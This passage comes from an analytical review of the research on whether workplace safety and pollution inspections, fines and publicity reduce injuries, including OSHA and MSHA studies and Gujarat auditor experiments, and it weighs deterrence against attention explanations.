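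The estimate of 1.8 fewer cases is uncertain for other reasons too. Li and Singleton could not match every inspection record to a workplace, and the true effect could be nearer 1.5 if they missed as many as they suspect. Their separate estimates by industry were 1.1 fewer cases in manufacturing, 0.1 fewer in a mixed group of other industries and 0.6 more in health services. None of these is statistically significant. All three show less improvement than the combined estimate, so it cannot simply be their average. This is probably because each calculation used a different range of workplaces around the cut-off. When Li and Singleton varied the range and the shape of the fitted curve, their estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.7 fewer cases.

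Johnson and colleagues applied a similar method to their own data and found that workplaces just above the cut-off had 7% fewer serious injuries the next year. That implies a fall of about 22% per inspection, more than twice their average from the lottery. Workplaces near the cut-off may respond unusually well to inspection. The effect may also weaken after the first year, which would lower the lottery figure because it is an average over five years.

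The evidence on how long improvements last is mixed. They lasted at least five years in California, and the fall in deaths that Lee and Taylor found persisted throughout their study, but Li and Singleton could detect an effect for only one year. Li and Singleton's later estimates use fewer workplaces and have wide margins of error. OSHA may also have inspected some of the comparison sites by then, as it did in the federal lottery, which would shrink the difference between inspected and comparison sites. An effect that fades somewhat but does not vanish would fit all of these results reasonably well.

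### Truthful audits and extra inspections in Gujarat

The American studies compare workplaces that were inspected with workplaces that were not. Two experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat changed other parts of the regulatory system. Both were about factory pollution. Preventing an injury saves a plant money, whereas cleaning up its smoke mostly benefits its neighbours.

Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to please it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. These plants got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other technicians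 repeated some of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was well above it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants in it cut their pollution. Both groups of plants were audited, so the difference can't be due to having a visitor on site. Managers probably already knew that their plant's emissions were too high. Under the new system the regulator was likely to find out too, which, on the deterrence account, gave them a reason to cut emissions. The experiment changed the auditors' assignment, pay and supervision together, so its results can't be used to separate the effect of each. This limits its usefulness for writing rules on who pays AI auditors.

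In the second experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo and colleagues (2018) worked with the same regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants, and required the extra visits to be random too. Compliance at these plants rose only slightly.

The main reason seems to be that few of the extra visits could lead to a serious penalty. The regulator reserved its harshest measures, such as closing a plant, for extreme violators, and the random visits found fewer of those than the visits it planned itself. Doubling visits barely changes the probability of a penalty if most of the new ones go to plants the regulator would not punish anyway. The regulator already knew roughly where the worst polluters were. The authors estimate that it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and the dirtiest up to ten times, and that a visit it chose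 to make reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

This is evidence against a simple version of the attention account, in which every visit is a useful reminder. It is weaker evidence about press guards, which can pay for themselves, than about pollution controls that bring the plant no return.

In the United States, Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented about twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing workplaces better, and nearly as many just by using four years of injury records instead of one.

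### What the total effect can say about the cause

A lottery measures the combined effect of everything an inspection involves. Near OSHA's cut-off, an inspection led to roughly five more citations and $6,156 in penalties on average (in 2009 dollars). The inspector also walked through the plant and may have given advice. Injuries could have fallen just because plants corrected those violations. Levine's testimony suggests that inspections may reduce injuries because plants repair the problems behind violations, learn from the inspector and become more aware of safety. He does not mention fear of future fines, but his results do not rule it out.

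Johnson and colleagues came closer to testing the threat of inspection by itself. They compared workplaces just above and just below the cut-offs, looking only at those that OSHA never selected for inspection because it lacked the resources. Being above a cut-off generally raised the chance of inspection by about 30 percentage points, but among these uninspected workplaces, injuries were no lower above the cut-off than below it.

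OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cut-offs usually moved from year to year. Most managers just above the cut-off could not have known that their risk of inspection had gone up, so the deterrence account does not predict that they would respond. The result still suggests that the improvements at inspected workplaces came from the visits and not from being on the list.

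OSHA's warning letters are a better test of attention, because they drew managers' attention to safety while raising the chance of an inspection by only 1.5 percentage points. OSHA sent them to workplaces above a lower cut-off, warning that their injury rates were high compared with the national average. Li and Singleton found no measurable improvement at that cut-off. If inspections work by attracting attention, a letter apparently does not attract enough of it. This is plausible, since a manager can ignore a letter more easily than an inspector on site.

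The most suggestive evidence on mechanism comes from sites that were not inspected. In *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) used the same federal lottery to study other sites owned by the inspected firm. Over the next four years, the rate of injuries involving days away from work fell by 2.2% at these sister sites, and by 7.7% at those in the same OSHA region. They could not detect any effect on other firms nearby.

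Correcting the violations at the inspected site cannot have made its sister sites safer, so forced correction could explain the result only if inspectors also visited the sister sites. That is possible, because OSHA gave a firm's other sites priority for inspection after some severe violations. The same policy gave firms a reason to fear further visits. OSHA could also treat a violation as repeated if another of the firm's sites had broken the same rule in the previous three years, so one citation raised the expected penalty for breaking that rule at the firm's other sites. But the improvement might equally have come from a worried head office telling every site to check its machines.

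Sister sites in the same industry as the inspected site did not improve more than other sister sites, even though they were the most likely to break the same rule and had the most to learn from the same advice. This fits attention slightly better than deterrence, but the estimates are too imprecise to put much weight on it. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to vary the fine or what managers knew about the chance of another visit, but these American lotteries varied only which sites were inspected.

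## Comparisons of inspections with and without fines

Other researchers have compared inspected sites that were fined with inspected sites that were not. Injuries usually fell after inspections that ended in a fine, called penalty inspections, and hardly changed after the rest. Because inspectors do not impose fines at random, this difference is weaker evidence for deterrence than it first appears. The researchers who did the early work came to think that attention explained it better.

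### Large factories from 1979 to 1985

Gray and Scholz matched the injury records of 6,842 manufacturing plants, most of them larger than average, with OSHA's inspection files for 1979 to 1985. Because OSHA tends to inspect the more dangerous plants, they compared yearly percentage changes in injuries instead of injury levels. They related each plant's change to whether it had received an inspection with a penalty in that year or the previous three, allowing for changes in employment and hours.

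In *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, the working paper behind Gray and Scholz's 1993 article, injuries fell by 22% over the few years after an inspection with a penalty. Inspections without a penalty appeared to have no effect. A plant with the sample's average workforce and injury rate had about 36 lost-workday injuries a year (ones that led to time off or restricted duties), so a 22% fall would mean about eight fewer. The fines were small, averaging about $700 per penalty inspection, based on Gray and Scholz's statement that a 10% rise in the average fine would have added $70.

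Ordinary regression on the same data gives a fall of only 15%. Gray and Mendeloff (2002), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, explain that the method behind the higher figure allows for OSHA's tendency to inspect plants whose injuries are already getting worse. If OSHA does this, those plants would have kept getting worse without a visit, so ordinary regression understates the visit's effect. Either way, the total effect was small, because only about 8% of the plants had a penalty inspection in a given year. The working paper estimates that all OSHA enforcement reduced injuries in the sample by about 2%.

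The contrast between fined and unfined plants is less informative than it looks, because many of the unfined plants had barely been inspected. For most of this period, an inspector on a planned visit began by checking the plant's injury records and left without issuing a fine if its injury rate was below the manufacturing average. Only about a third of the plant-years with an inspection included a fine, compared with about two-thirds in later periods. Such a brief visit gives managers little to correct or worry about, so it is no surprise that injuries stayed the same.

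Inspections that led to a fine also nearly always included a citation for a serious violation (Gray and Mendeloff report an overlap of 95% to 99%). The data therefore cannot separate the effect of paying a fine from the effect of having a serious hazard to fix.

### Why Gray and Scholz preferred attention

Gray and Scholz predicted that managers would respond to an unusually bad year by focusing on safety, and the data seemed to support this. They estimated that an unexpected rise in a plant's injuries was followed by offsetting changes of 49% in the first year, 32% in the second and 13% in the third, which together cancelled almost all of the rise. They argued that luck could not explain this, because a chance return to normal should be over within a year.

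That argument appears to be mistaken. Suppose a plant's injuries vary at random around a fixed average and its managers never react. If a researcher predicts each year's change from the previous three changes, as Gray and Scholz did, the expected offsets are 75%, 50% and 25%, because all three changes help to show how far last year was from the average. If the average also drifts, with yearly shifts about 70% as large as the random variation, the offsets become 49%, 24% and 9%, which are close to those Gray and Scholz found. Managers may still have reacted to bad years, but these offsets could have arisen without any reaction.

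Their evidence from fines is stronger. OSHA inspected about a quarter of these plants every year, so managers should have had a fair idea of the risk and, on the deterrence account, learned little from an ordinary fine. Yet injuries fell after a fine even when Gray and Scholz allowed for the penalty each plant could have expected. Most of the fall came in the first and second years after the inspection. Gray and Scholz took the delay as a sign that organisations shift their attention slowly, though new equipment takes time to order and install whatever the motive.

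The same regressions also showed evidence of deterrence. Injuries fell at plants whose predicted risk of a fine had gone up, whether or not OSHA had fined them, and this effect was larger than the effect of a plant's own inspection. Gray and Scholz estimated that 10% more penalty inspections would cut injuries by 1.6%, while a 10% higher average fine would cut them by about 0.9%, although a risk-neutral firm should respond equally to both. They suggested that OSHA could prevent more injuries by doing more inspections, even if that meant lower fines.

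One weakness is that they based the predicted risk of a fine partly on a plant's accidents in the previous two years, so it rose after a period with many accidents, when injuries were likely to fall anyway. They tried to correct for this, but one result was still the opposite of what deterrence predicts, with injuries rising in the same year as the predicted risk of a fine.

### A smaller effect in the 1990s

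Gray and Mendeloff repeated the analysis with later data and found that most of the effect had disappeared. *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injury* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) then found a large effect again among Pennsylvania manufacturers between 1998 and 2005.

| Period | Plants | Fall in injuries after a penalty inspection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
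| 1979–85 | Manufacturers in federal OSHA states, nearly half with 250 or more workers | 15%, or 22% with the correction for worsening plants | Gray and Mendeloff |
| 1987–91 | Manufacturers in federal OSHA states, with more small plants | 8%, or 15% with the correction | Gray and Mendeloff |
| 1992–98 | Manufacturers in federal OSHA states, over half with 250 or more workers | 1% (not significant), or about 7% with the correction | Gray and Mendeloff |
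| 1998–2005 | Single-site manufacturers in Pennsylvania | 19–24% a year for two years | Haviland and colleagues |

The 7% estimate is the least reliable of these figures. The correction needs complete injury records, which only 860 plants had in 1992–98, and nearly all of those plants had more than 250 workers. Inspections without a fine had no significant effect in any of the periods. This result is more informative for the later years, after OSHA had begun to drop its records-only visits.

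The decline in the effect of penalty inspections between 1979 and 1998 occurred in nearly every group of plants, so a change in the mix of plants cannot explain it. Employers were increasingly putting injured workers on restricted duties instead of sending them home, and penalty inspections had never reduced restricted-duty cases, even in 1979–85. Gray and Mendeloff calculate that the growth of these cases could account for over a third of the decline. They could not explain why inspections failed to prevent these cases.

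Another of Gray and Mendeloff's suggestions fits the attention account. The cost of workers' compensation rose through the 1980s and peaked in the early 1990s, which gave managers a reason to think about injuries all the time. If they were already thinking about injuries, an inspector had less to remind them of. Deterrence could also help explain the decline. By the 1990s OSHA was doing over a third fewer inspections and collecting less in penalties, so a fined plant had less reason to expect another visit. Gray and Mendeloff thought this drop in enforcement could explain only a small part of the decline, and they did not reach a clear explanation.

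Fines still seemed to reduce injuries at smaller workplaces. Mendeloff and Gray (2003), in *The Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, added states that run their own inspections to the 1992–98 data. Lost-workday injuries fell after penalty inspections at workplaces with fewer than 100 employees, although the result was only weakly significant. They found no sign of an effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees. They suggested that inspections have the most effect where OSHA has rarely been before and where firms have little in-house safety expertise, which seems to fit learning better than deterrence.

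They also found, to their surprise, that health inspections with penalties reduced injuries while safety inspections did not. Health inspectors mainly look for hazards such as chemicals, dust and noise, so correcting the hazards they cite would not obviously prevent many cuts and falls. A general increase in attention to safety would explain the result better, but the result came from one of many comparisons between types of inspection and could be a fluke.

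Plants that OSHA inspected but did not fine reported more injuries afterwards than plants it had not inspected. This rise was about half as large as the fall in injuries after inspections with fines. Mendeloff and Gray wondered whether a "clean bill of health" encourages managers to stop worrying about safety. If the rise is real, and two-thirds of inspections end in fines, the average inspection reduces injuries by only half as much as an inspection with a fine.

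Deterrence could produce the same result, because a manager who gets through an inspection without a fine may conclude that the next one won't bring a fine either. Better record-keeping could also produce it, since inspectors often make firms record injuries they had left out. The rise may also be noise, as the same report says that inspections without penalties had no impact.

Haviland and colleagues avoided part of the record-keeping problem by using workers' compensation data. They studied single-site manufacturers with more than ten employees, and found no effect at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees, or after inspections without penalties. They concluded that inspections had probably become more effective since the 1990s. But over half of the plants in the 1992–98 federal sample had 250 or more workers, roughly the size group in which the Pennsylvania study found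 no effect from penalties. Some of the apparent increase in effectiveness may therefore reflect the switch to smaller firms.

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, classes the Pennsylvania research as a controlled before-and-after study. This design can account for trends that affect all plants, but the fined plants might have changed differently from the others even without the fines. For example, a plant fined in an unusually bad year would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

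### Injuries that no standard covers

The kinds of injury that become less common after a fine give a better clue to the cause. In *Inside the Black Box*, Mendeloff and Gray (2005) considered three ways a plant might respond. It might correct only the hazards the inspector cited, in which case a citation for a missing guard should prevent only injuries such as crushed hands. It might try harder to obey OSHA's rules in general, which should reduce any injury the rules cover. Or its managers might pay more attention to all aspects of safety, which should also reduce injuries the rules don't cover.

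Strained backs are the best example of an injury that no specific OSHA rule covers, since OSHA has no standard on lifting or repetitive movement. It sometimes cites employers for poor ergonomics under a general clause, but this is a much weaker tool than a specific rule. Such exertion injuries made up nearly half of all manufacturing injuries that kept workers at home. By contrast, OSHA has many rules on guarding machines and often cites employers for breaking them.

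Mendeloff and Gray allowed four years for a penalty inspection to have an effect. Over that period, at plants with fewer than 250 workers, exertion injuries fell by about 10% and injuries from bumping into objects fell by about 6%, though they judged both types to be largely outside the rules. Eye abrasions and harmful exposures, which the rules do cover, fell by about 4% each. Injuries from getting caught in machinery or other objects fell by about 3%, which could easily be chance, and they found no fall when counting only injuries from getting caught in running machinery.

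If plants had only corrected the cited hazards, exertion injuries should have stayed the same. Deterrence alone also does not easily explain the result, since a plant was unlikely to be fined over strained backs. Mendeloff and Gray took the result as support for the attention account, but thought it likely that all three responses occur to some extent.

One of the paper's reviewers suggested another explanation, that managers might have aimed only at the hazards OSHA regulates but used broad measures such as safety training, which also teaches people to lift properly. A manager who cared only about fines could therefore still have prevented strained backs. Mendeloff and Gray replied that the observable results of this explanation would be consistent with their model. That is true, but it makes the test better evidence of how widely injuries fell than of what managers were thinking.

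The contrast between exertion and machinery injuries is also less certain than it looks. Mendeloff and Gray could not rule out that injuries covered by the rules and injuries not covered by them fell by the same proportion. Some of the gap may come from how they calculated the changes. They added one to every injury count before taking logarithms, to avoid the logarithm of zero, and this shrinks the measured change for rare injuries. A fall from ten cases to nine shows up as about 9.5%, but a fall from an average of one case to 0.9 shows up as only about 5%. Caught-in injuries were about a sixth as common as exertion injuries in their full sample, so an equal percentage fall in both would have looked smaller for caught-in injuries. None of this affects the main finding that exertion injuries fell.

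Mendeloff and Gray themselves raise a bigger worry, that employers may change how they handle injured workers. The study had details only of injuries that kept workers off work. An employer can remove an injury from that category by giving the worker a light job, which is easier with a sore back than a crushed hand. In manufacturing as a whole, exertion injuries with days away from work fell by 34% between 1992 and 1998, while crushing injuries rose by 3%. If a fine prompts a plant to bring injured people back on restricted duties, exertion injuries will seem to fall even if nobody is safer.

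The evidence that reclassification happened is mixed. Restricted-duty cases usually rose after penalty inspections, but the rise was statistically significant only at unionised workplaces, about a quarter of the sample. Mendeloff and Gray concluded that reclassification could have biased their results, but that they had not shown it did.

They also examined what inspectors had cited at plants of the same size in states where federal OSHA does the inspections. After citations under the general rule on personal protective equipment, such as goggles and gloves, eye abrasions and caught-in injuries both fell by about 25% over four years. (The printed estimate for caught-in injuries is 16.4% a year, but this appears to be a misprint for 6.4%, which would match the text.) Goggles protect eyes, so part of the improvement probably came from plants correcting the cited problem. But exertion injuries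 such as back strains, which goggles do not prevent, also fell by nearly 30%, though the statistical support for this is weaker.

Citations for missing machine guards had no detectable effect on caught-in injuries, which guards should prevent. For the stamping plant with the unguarded press, this suggests that most of the benefit of an inspection may not come from fitting the guard. Guards may still be useful, but a press can stand unguarded for years without hurting anyone, so the injuries a guard prevents may be too rare to show up in a few years of injury counts.

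Some of the individual results are probably accidental. Mendeloff and Gray tested five standards against eight types of injury, and about two of those forty comparisons should look significant by chance. For instance, citations for machine guards seemed to reduce falls from heights, which makes little sense.

The protective-equipment result has held up better. Haviland, Burns and colleagues, including Gray and Mendeloff, tested it again with the Pennsylvania data in *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (2010). Penalty inspections again reduced injuries unrelated to OSHA's standards as well as related ones, and protective-equipment citations again had the largest effect. The two studies use different injury records, so the result is less likely to be a fluke. But the Pennsylvania study also counted only lost-time injuries, so it doesn't show whether employers were preventing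 injuries or moving injured workers to light duties.

### Small fines and large ones

If plants weigh the cost of future penalties, larger fines should change their behaviour more. Mendeloff and Gray tried measuring enforcement by total penalties and by the number of violations, but a yes-or-no measure of whether the plant had had a penalty inspection generally worked better. The attention account predicts this if any fine, whatever its size, makes managers take notice. They point out that the result could also mean that repeated inspections have diminishing effects. Differences in the size of fines would also have little effect if nearly all of them were too small to matter to a manufacturer.

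Watson's figures on fines are weak evidence in the same direction. In inspections between 2000 and 2015, the average fine for failing to provide protective equipment was $80 per worker, compared with $2,700 for violations involving machine guards and the related training. Protective-equipment citations, which seemed to prevent the most injuries, therefore carried much smaller fines than machine-guard citations, for which Mendeloff and Gray detected no benefit. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different years and industries and may group the rules differently.

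Watson's main results concern how fined plants fared as businesses. All the plants in the study were having their first OSHA inspection, which OSHA had planned and the plants had no reason to expect. Watson paired about 3,600 fined plants with the same number of similar plants that were not fined, matching them by state, industry and year, and followed them for up to four years before and after the inspection. Because all the plants were inspected, the results reflect the fine and the violations behind it rather than the inspection itself.

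Employment at plants fined less than $100 per worker rose by nearly 5% at its peak compared with unfined plants, or about two extra jobs at an average plant of 50 workers. These lightly fined plants' yearly chance of closing fell by about half a percentage point, from a base of around 1%. Plants with higher fines lost a similar share of jobs immediately after the inspection, and their yearly chance of closing rose by about 0.7 percentage points, a 70% increase.

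Most of these estimates are uncertain. The employment changes faded within a few years. Averaged over the whole period after the inspection, employment rose 1.7% after low fines and fell 0.9% after high ones, but neither change is statistically significant. The average rise in closures after high fines could also be due to chance, and the fall after low fines is only weakly significant. The most reliable result is that plants with high fines paid new recruits about 4% more afterwards. Watson interprets this as an effect of a damaged reputation. The higher pay would then be a cost on top of the fine, which would support the deterrence account.

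If low fines leave plants healthier, those plants had probably been missing safety improvements that paid for themselves, through mistaken beliefs or neglect. Watson also cites joint work with Bloom and colleagues in which management practices improved at plants after OSHA enforcement. An order to fix a press may lead managers to reconsider how they run the rest of the factory.

Some of Watson's evidence does not fit the model. The model implies that hazards with high fines should be less profitable to correct. Watson used keywords in the text of more than 200 OSHA standards to estimate what each would cost to follow, and the standards with higher fines appeared slightly cheaper to follow. Watson suggested that correcting serious hazards may have hidden costs, such as slower production, but had no direct measure of these costs at the plants in the study.

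The fines may also have done little by themselves. OSHA bases a fine mainly on how dangerous the violation is, so plants with large fines may have been badly run and already more likely to close. Watson matched plants on characteristics such as size, age and payroll, but not on quality of management. The paired plants had followed similar trends before the inspection, which partly eases this concern. Watson did not measure injuries, so the results cannot show whether larger fines made anyone safer.

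### What a fine might stand in for

Fines may seem to reduce injuries because inspectors fine the plants with the most to fix. Suppose an inspector finds an unguarded press and bare wiring in one plant and nothing wrong in another. The first plant gets a fine and an order to make repairs, and its injuries fall. The second gets neither, and its injuries stay the same. A researcher comparing the two would find that injuries fell only after the inspection with a fine, even though both plants might have done the same if the law had kept the orders but abolished the fines.

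Repairs to cited hazards cannot easily explain the fall in exertion injuries. But a plant with neglected machine guards and wiring may have been going through a temporary decline in safety in which workers also lifted badly, and some of its problems might have eased without an inspection. To rule this out, a regulator would have to find plants with equally serious violations and waive the fine for some of them at random. No study comparing fined and unfined plants had such data.

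The random inspections in California provide a rough check on the size of the effect. Injuries there fell by an average of 9.4% across all inspected firms, fined or not. If two-thirds of those firms were fined, as in the federal system at around that time, and the others did not improve, injuries at the fined firms would have fallen by about 14%, well below the 19% to 24% a year in Pennsylvania. The firms and injury measures differ, but the gap is what one would expect if some of the Pennsylvania plants were going to improve anyway.

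Reviewers have tended to interpret the evidence as deterrence. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, combined studies from Europe and North America and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a range of 3% to 43%. Citing earlier reviews, they attribute the benefit of inspections mainly to a "deterrent" effect when sanctions may follow. But their estimate compares inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sanctions. A larger effect after sanctions wouldn't favour deterrence over attention either, if fines make managers take an inspector's findings seriously.

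Schubert and colleagues also mention earlier evidence that the first inspection improves compliance the most. The attention account has trouble explaining this, because managers who get distracted should benefit from further reminders. The pattern is easier to explain if the first inspector finds most of the hazards, teaches managers rules they did not know, or corrects their idea of how likely a fine is. But later inspections might also seem to achieve less because the guards and railings installed after the first one are still in place.

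## Changes in inspection rates, fines and publicity

Regulators sometimes increase only fines or only inspections. On the attention account, extra inspections should usually do more than larger fines, while a risk-neutral firm should respond equally to both. US mines experienced both changes in 2007, about six months apart.

### Higher fines, then more inspections, at US mines

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must make four regular inspections a year at every underground mine and two at every surface mine. Mine managers can therefore always expect an inspection, unlike the owner of an average factory. In April 2007 MSHA raised its fines. An example published with the new rules showed that the average fine at one coal mine would have risen from $68 to $586. In October MSHA announced the 100 Percent Plan, promising to carry out every inspection the law required, which it had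 been failing to do.

Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, followed accidents through both changes, using records from 2004 to 2009. They detected no effect from the fines, although penalties more than tripled, from about $390 to $1,260 a quarter at the average surface mine and from about $7,000 to $26,000 at the average underground mine. (Their table labels these amounts as hundreds of dollars. That must be a slip, because surface mines had fewer than two violations a quarter.)

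The inspection analysis compared mines whose local MSHA office had raised its inspection rate by more than the median with mines whose office had not. The "before" figures below cover the last nine months of 2007, when the higher fines already applied, and the "after" figures cover 2008 and 2009.

| Mines | Regular inspections per quarter, before and after | Accidents per quarter, before and after | Change in accidents |
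|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, larger rise in inspections | 0.34, 0.48 | 0.348, 0.318 | −9% |
| Surface, other | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.235, 0.220 | −6% |
| Underground, larger rise in inspections | 0.88, 0.98 | 2.729, 2.492 | −9% |
| Underground, other | 1.01, 0.97 | 1.652, 1.455 | −12% |

Despite these seemingly small differences, Gmeiner and Gmeiner report that the extra inspections reduced accidents by about 42% at surface mines and 22% at underground ones. They base these figures on changes in accident trends. Accidents at the mines with more inspections had been roughly flat before the plan and then began to fall. At surface mines, the trend shifted downward by 0.073 accidents per quarter each year. Over two years that comes to 0.146, which is 42% of the starting level of 0.348. At the other mines, accidents were already falling before 2007 and continued to fall at about the same pace.

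The 42% and 22% are therefore the gaps at the end of 2009, and the average gaps over the two years would be about half as large. Both figures also depend on the assumption that accidents would otherwise have stayed on their earlier path. The trend shifted more at mines where inspections rose the most, which is some support for a real effect.

The finding on fines is weaker than it sounds because Gmeiner and Gmeiner could look for a response only in the last nine months of 2007. They attributed any change in trend from 2008 onwards to the inspection plan. For surface mines with more inspections, the estimated change in trend during those nine months was a fall of 0.088 accidents per quarter per year, slightly steeper than the fall they attribute to inspections. This estimate was not statistically significant, and the estimates for the other groups include both rises and falls. The fines may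 have had no effect or about as much effect as the inspections.

Li (2020), cited by Gmeiner and Gmeiner, did find that coal mines were safer after the increase in fines. Li looked at flagrant violations, the most serious kind, for which fines can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Few mines ever had one, so an effect on those mines could easily be missed in an industry-wide average.

They suggest that mines may treat a fine as the price of permission to break a rule. This could explain why a small fine does little, but not why tripling it made no difference, because firms normally buy less of something when its price triples. Their other suggestion, that fines were still too small to matter, is more convincing.

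### Limits of the mining result

MSHA increased inspections only after it had raised fines, so an inspector in 2008 could impose a much larger penalty than one in 2006. The result therefore applies to inspections backed by the higher fines, and nobody knows whether the same inspections would have achieved as much under the old ones.

More inspections also meant more corrections. Violations found per quarter rose from 1.9 to 2.6 at surface mines with more inspections, and from about 25 to 30 at underground mines with more inspections. Over half of all citations required the mine to fix the problem within a day. Gmeiner and Gmeiner wanted to measure the effect of the threat of inspection, but they accept that some of the improvement may have come from these repairs.

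In August 2007, between the April fines and the October plan, the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah collapsed and killed six miners. Three rescue workers died later. Other mines might have become more careful after hearing about the disaster. Gmeiner and Gmeiner argue that such a reaction should have appeared at all mines, not mainly where inspections increased. Their argument does not fully hold if the reaction was strongest near Utah, since many of the surface mines where inspections increased were in western states. But when they kept only states with both kinds of mine, which removed Utah from the surface sample, the estimated effect grew, so the disaster is unlikely to explain the surface result.

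The size of the effect is harder to believe. Underground mines with more inspections received about 0.1 extra regular inspections per quarter, or one every two and a half years. If that cut accidents by 0.59 per quarter, each extra inspection prevented about six accidents. By comparison, each OSHA inspection at a high-risk workplace prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years. The mining figure includes minor accidents, but it is still very large for mines that inspectors already visited often.

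The contrast appears to favour attention over deterrence. Accidents showed no clear response when expected fines more than tripled in April 2007, but began to fall when the inspection rate later rose at surface mines and expected fines there rose by perhaps another 40%. Gmeiner and Gmeiner also grouped mines by how far their local office had fallen short of the legal minimum number of inspections, because managers had most reason to expect more visits where the shortfall was largest. Accidents followed the actual increase in inspections more consistently than the expected increase. Attention would explain this, because managers can ignore an announcement more easily than an inspector, but so would reasonable doubt about whether MSHA would keep its promise.

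An earlier study of underground coal mines, Kniesner and Leeth's *Data Mining Mining Data* (2003), estimated more than 200 versions of a model linking MSHA's enforcement to injuries, and most showed no significant effect. Kniesner and Leeth then deliberately used the version most favourable to the agency and still concluded that its enforcement was not cost-effective. They estimated that moving a quarter of the enforcement budget to programmes such as heart-disease screening and defibrillators would save miners almost 700,000 years of life.

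Defenders of OSHA often blame weak results on rare inspections. Kniesner and Leeth chose underground coal mining because every mine must be inspected at least once a quarter, which rules out that explanation. But since every mine already gets regular visits, comparing mines shows the effect of a few more visits, not what would happen if visits stopped. A manager who sees inspectors every few weeks may learn little from another visit and have little need for a reminder.

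The two studies also measured different things. Kniesner and Leeth, as Gmeiner and Gmeiner describe them, looked at how mines responded to inspections and citations they had already received. Gmeiner and Gmeiner found only small, short-lived effects of that kind in earlier versions of their paper. They found a larger effect from a lasting change in how often inspectors visited. If both findings are right, a single visit to an underground mine does little, but a mine that expects more visits becomes safer, which is more consistent with deterrence than with a series of brief reminders.

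### Disasters at other mines

A mining disaster can change what managers at other mines think about safety, even if no inspector visits them. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) studied the five US coal disasters between 2000 and 2014 that killed five or more people. It excluded the mines where the disasters happened and compared changes at other mines in the same state with changes at mines elsewhere.

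In the second year after a disaster, the rate of less severe accidents at these mines was 18% lower and output per hour was 11% lower. Deaths fell by 80%, but this figure is doubtful because deaths also seemed unusually low in some quarters before the disasters. Census data suggest that coal companies in the affected states employed about 280 more managers and supervisors on average, an increase of over 40%. The companies probably hired some of these staff to improve safety.

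MSHA did not noticeably increase inspections or penalties at the other mines, so extra enforcement can't explain the improvement. Managers may have expected more enforcement, but this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation because the clearest improvements came in the second year. By then, managers would have noticed that enforcement hadn't changed, since inspectors visited the average underground coal mine about six times a quarter, counting visits of every kind.

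Gowrisankaran and colleagues think a disaster raises the cost that a mine attaches to its next accident. In their model, a mine adds safety staff until

c = −w × g′(A)

where c is the cost to the mine of one more accident, w is the wage, and g(A) is the amount of safety work per production worker needed to hold the accident rate at A. The right-hand side is what it costs to prevent one more accident. If c goes up, the mine chooses a lower accident rate and pays for it with less coal per hour worked.

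After a disaster, c, the loss managers believe an accident would cause, could rise because the public, the courts and regulators become readier to blame a company for the next one. Prosecutors eventually brought criminal charges against the head of Massey Energy over the 2010 explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people. A manager can't learn from a few uneventful inspections that this risk is small, so fear of blame could last longer than fear of inspectors. But c could also rise because a nearby disaster reminded managers of explosions after they had stopped thinking about them. The model works the same way in both cases because it requires only a change in c.

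Using standard values for preventing deaths and injuries, Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that the extra safety was worth $1.93 per hour worked, while the lost productivity cost at least $4.84. This is evidence against the version of the attention account in which managers merely rediscover cheap, profitable repairs, since such repairs should not have reduced output so much. Managers either expected the next accident to cost them far more than usual or overreacted because a disaster was fresh in their minds.

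The reduction in accidents did not clearly last beyond two years. Public interest was also local. Google searches for "mining accident" in Utah peaked after the Crandall Canyon disaster and barely changed after disasters in other states. Both facts fit the attention explanation, but memories of blame and prosecution could fade in the same way. A nearby disaster probably frightens managers, and fear makes them notice hazards and expect worse consequences.

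After a death at the mine itself, inspections rose by 31% in the following year. Less severe accidents fell by 14% in the second year, with no detectable change in severe accidents or productivity. That fall was not much smaller than the 18% fall that followed a disaster at somebody else's mine, after which inspections did not increase. The events are too different for a clean comparison, but the extra inspections do not appear to have reduced accidents much further.

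These results also make it harder to isolate the effects of the changes MSHA made to its fines and inspections around 2007. West Virginia and Kentucky, which have many of the country's underground mines, had mining disasters in 2006. A response that peaked in the second year would have reached other mines in those states in 2007 and 2008, just as MSHA was making its changes.

### Press releases about fined workplaces

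Matthew Johnson, who also worked on the federal lottery studies of OSHA inspections, used the agency's press-release policy to separate the effect of publicity from the effects of fines and visits. From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices were supposed to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases named the employer and described the violations, and OSHA sent them to local newspapers and trade publications. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties that high.

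Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened near workplaces with penalties just above the cut-off with what happened near those just below it. A plant fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, except that the first is more likely to appear in the local paper. OSHA did not publicise the cut-off, so employers had no obvious way to stay below it, and Johnson's 2017 draft found no sign that penalties bunched on either side.

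OSHA can count violations only at the plants it inspects, and press releases might change which plants those are, for instance by leading more workers to complain. Johnson therefore relied on later inspections that were not triggered by events at the workplace, such as those OSHA planned in advance.

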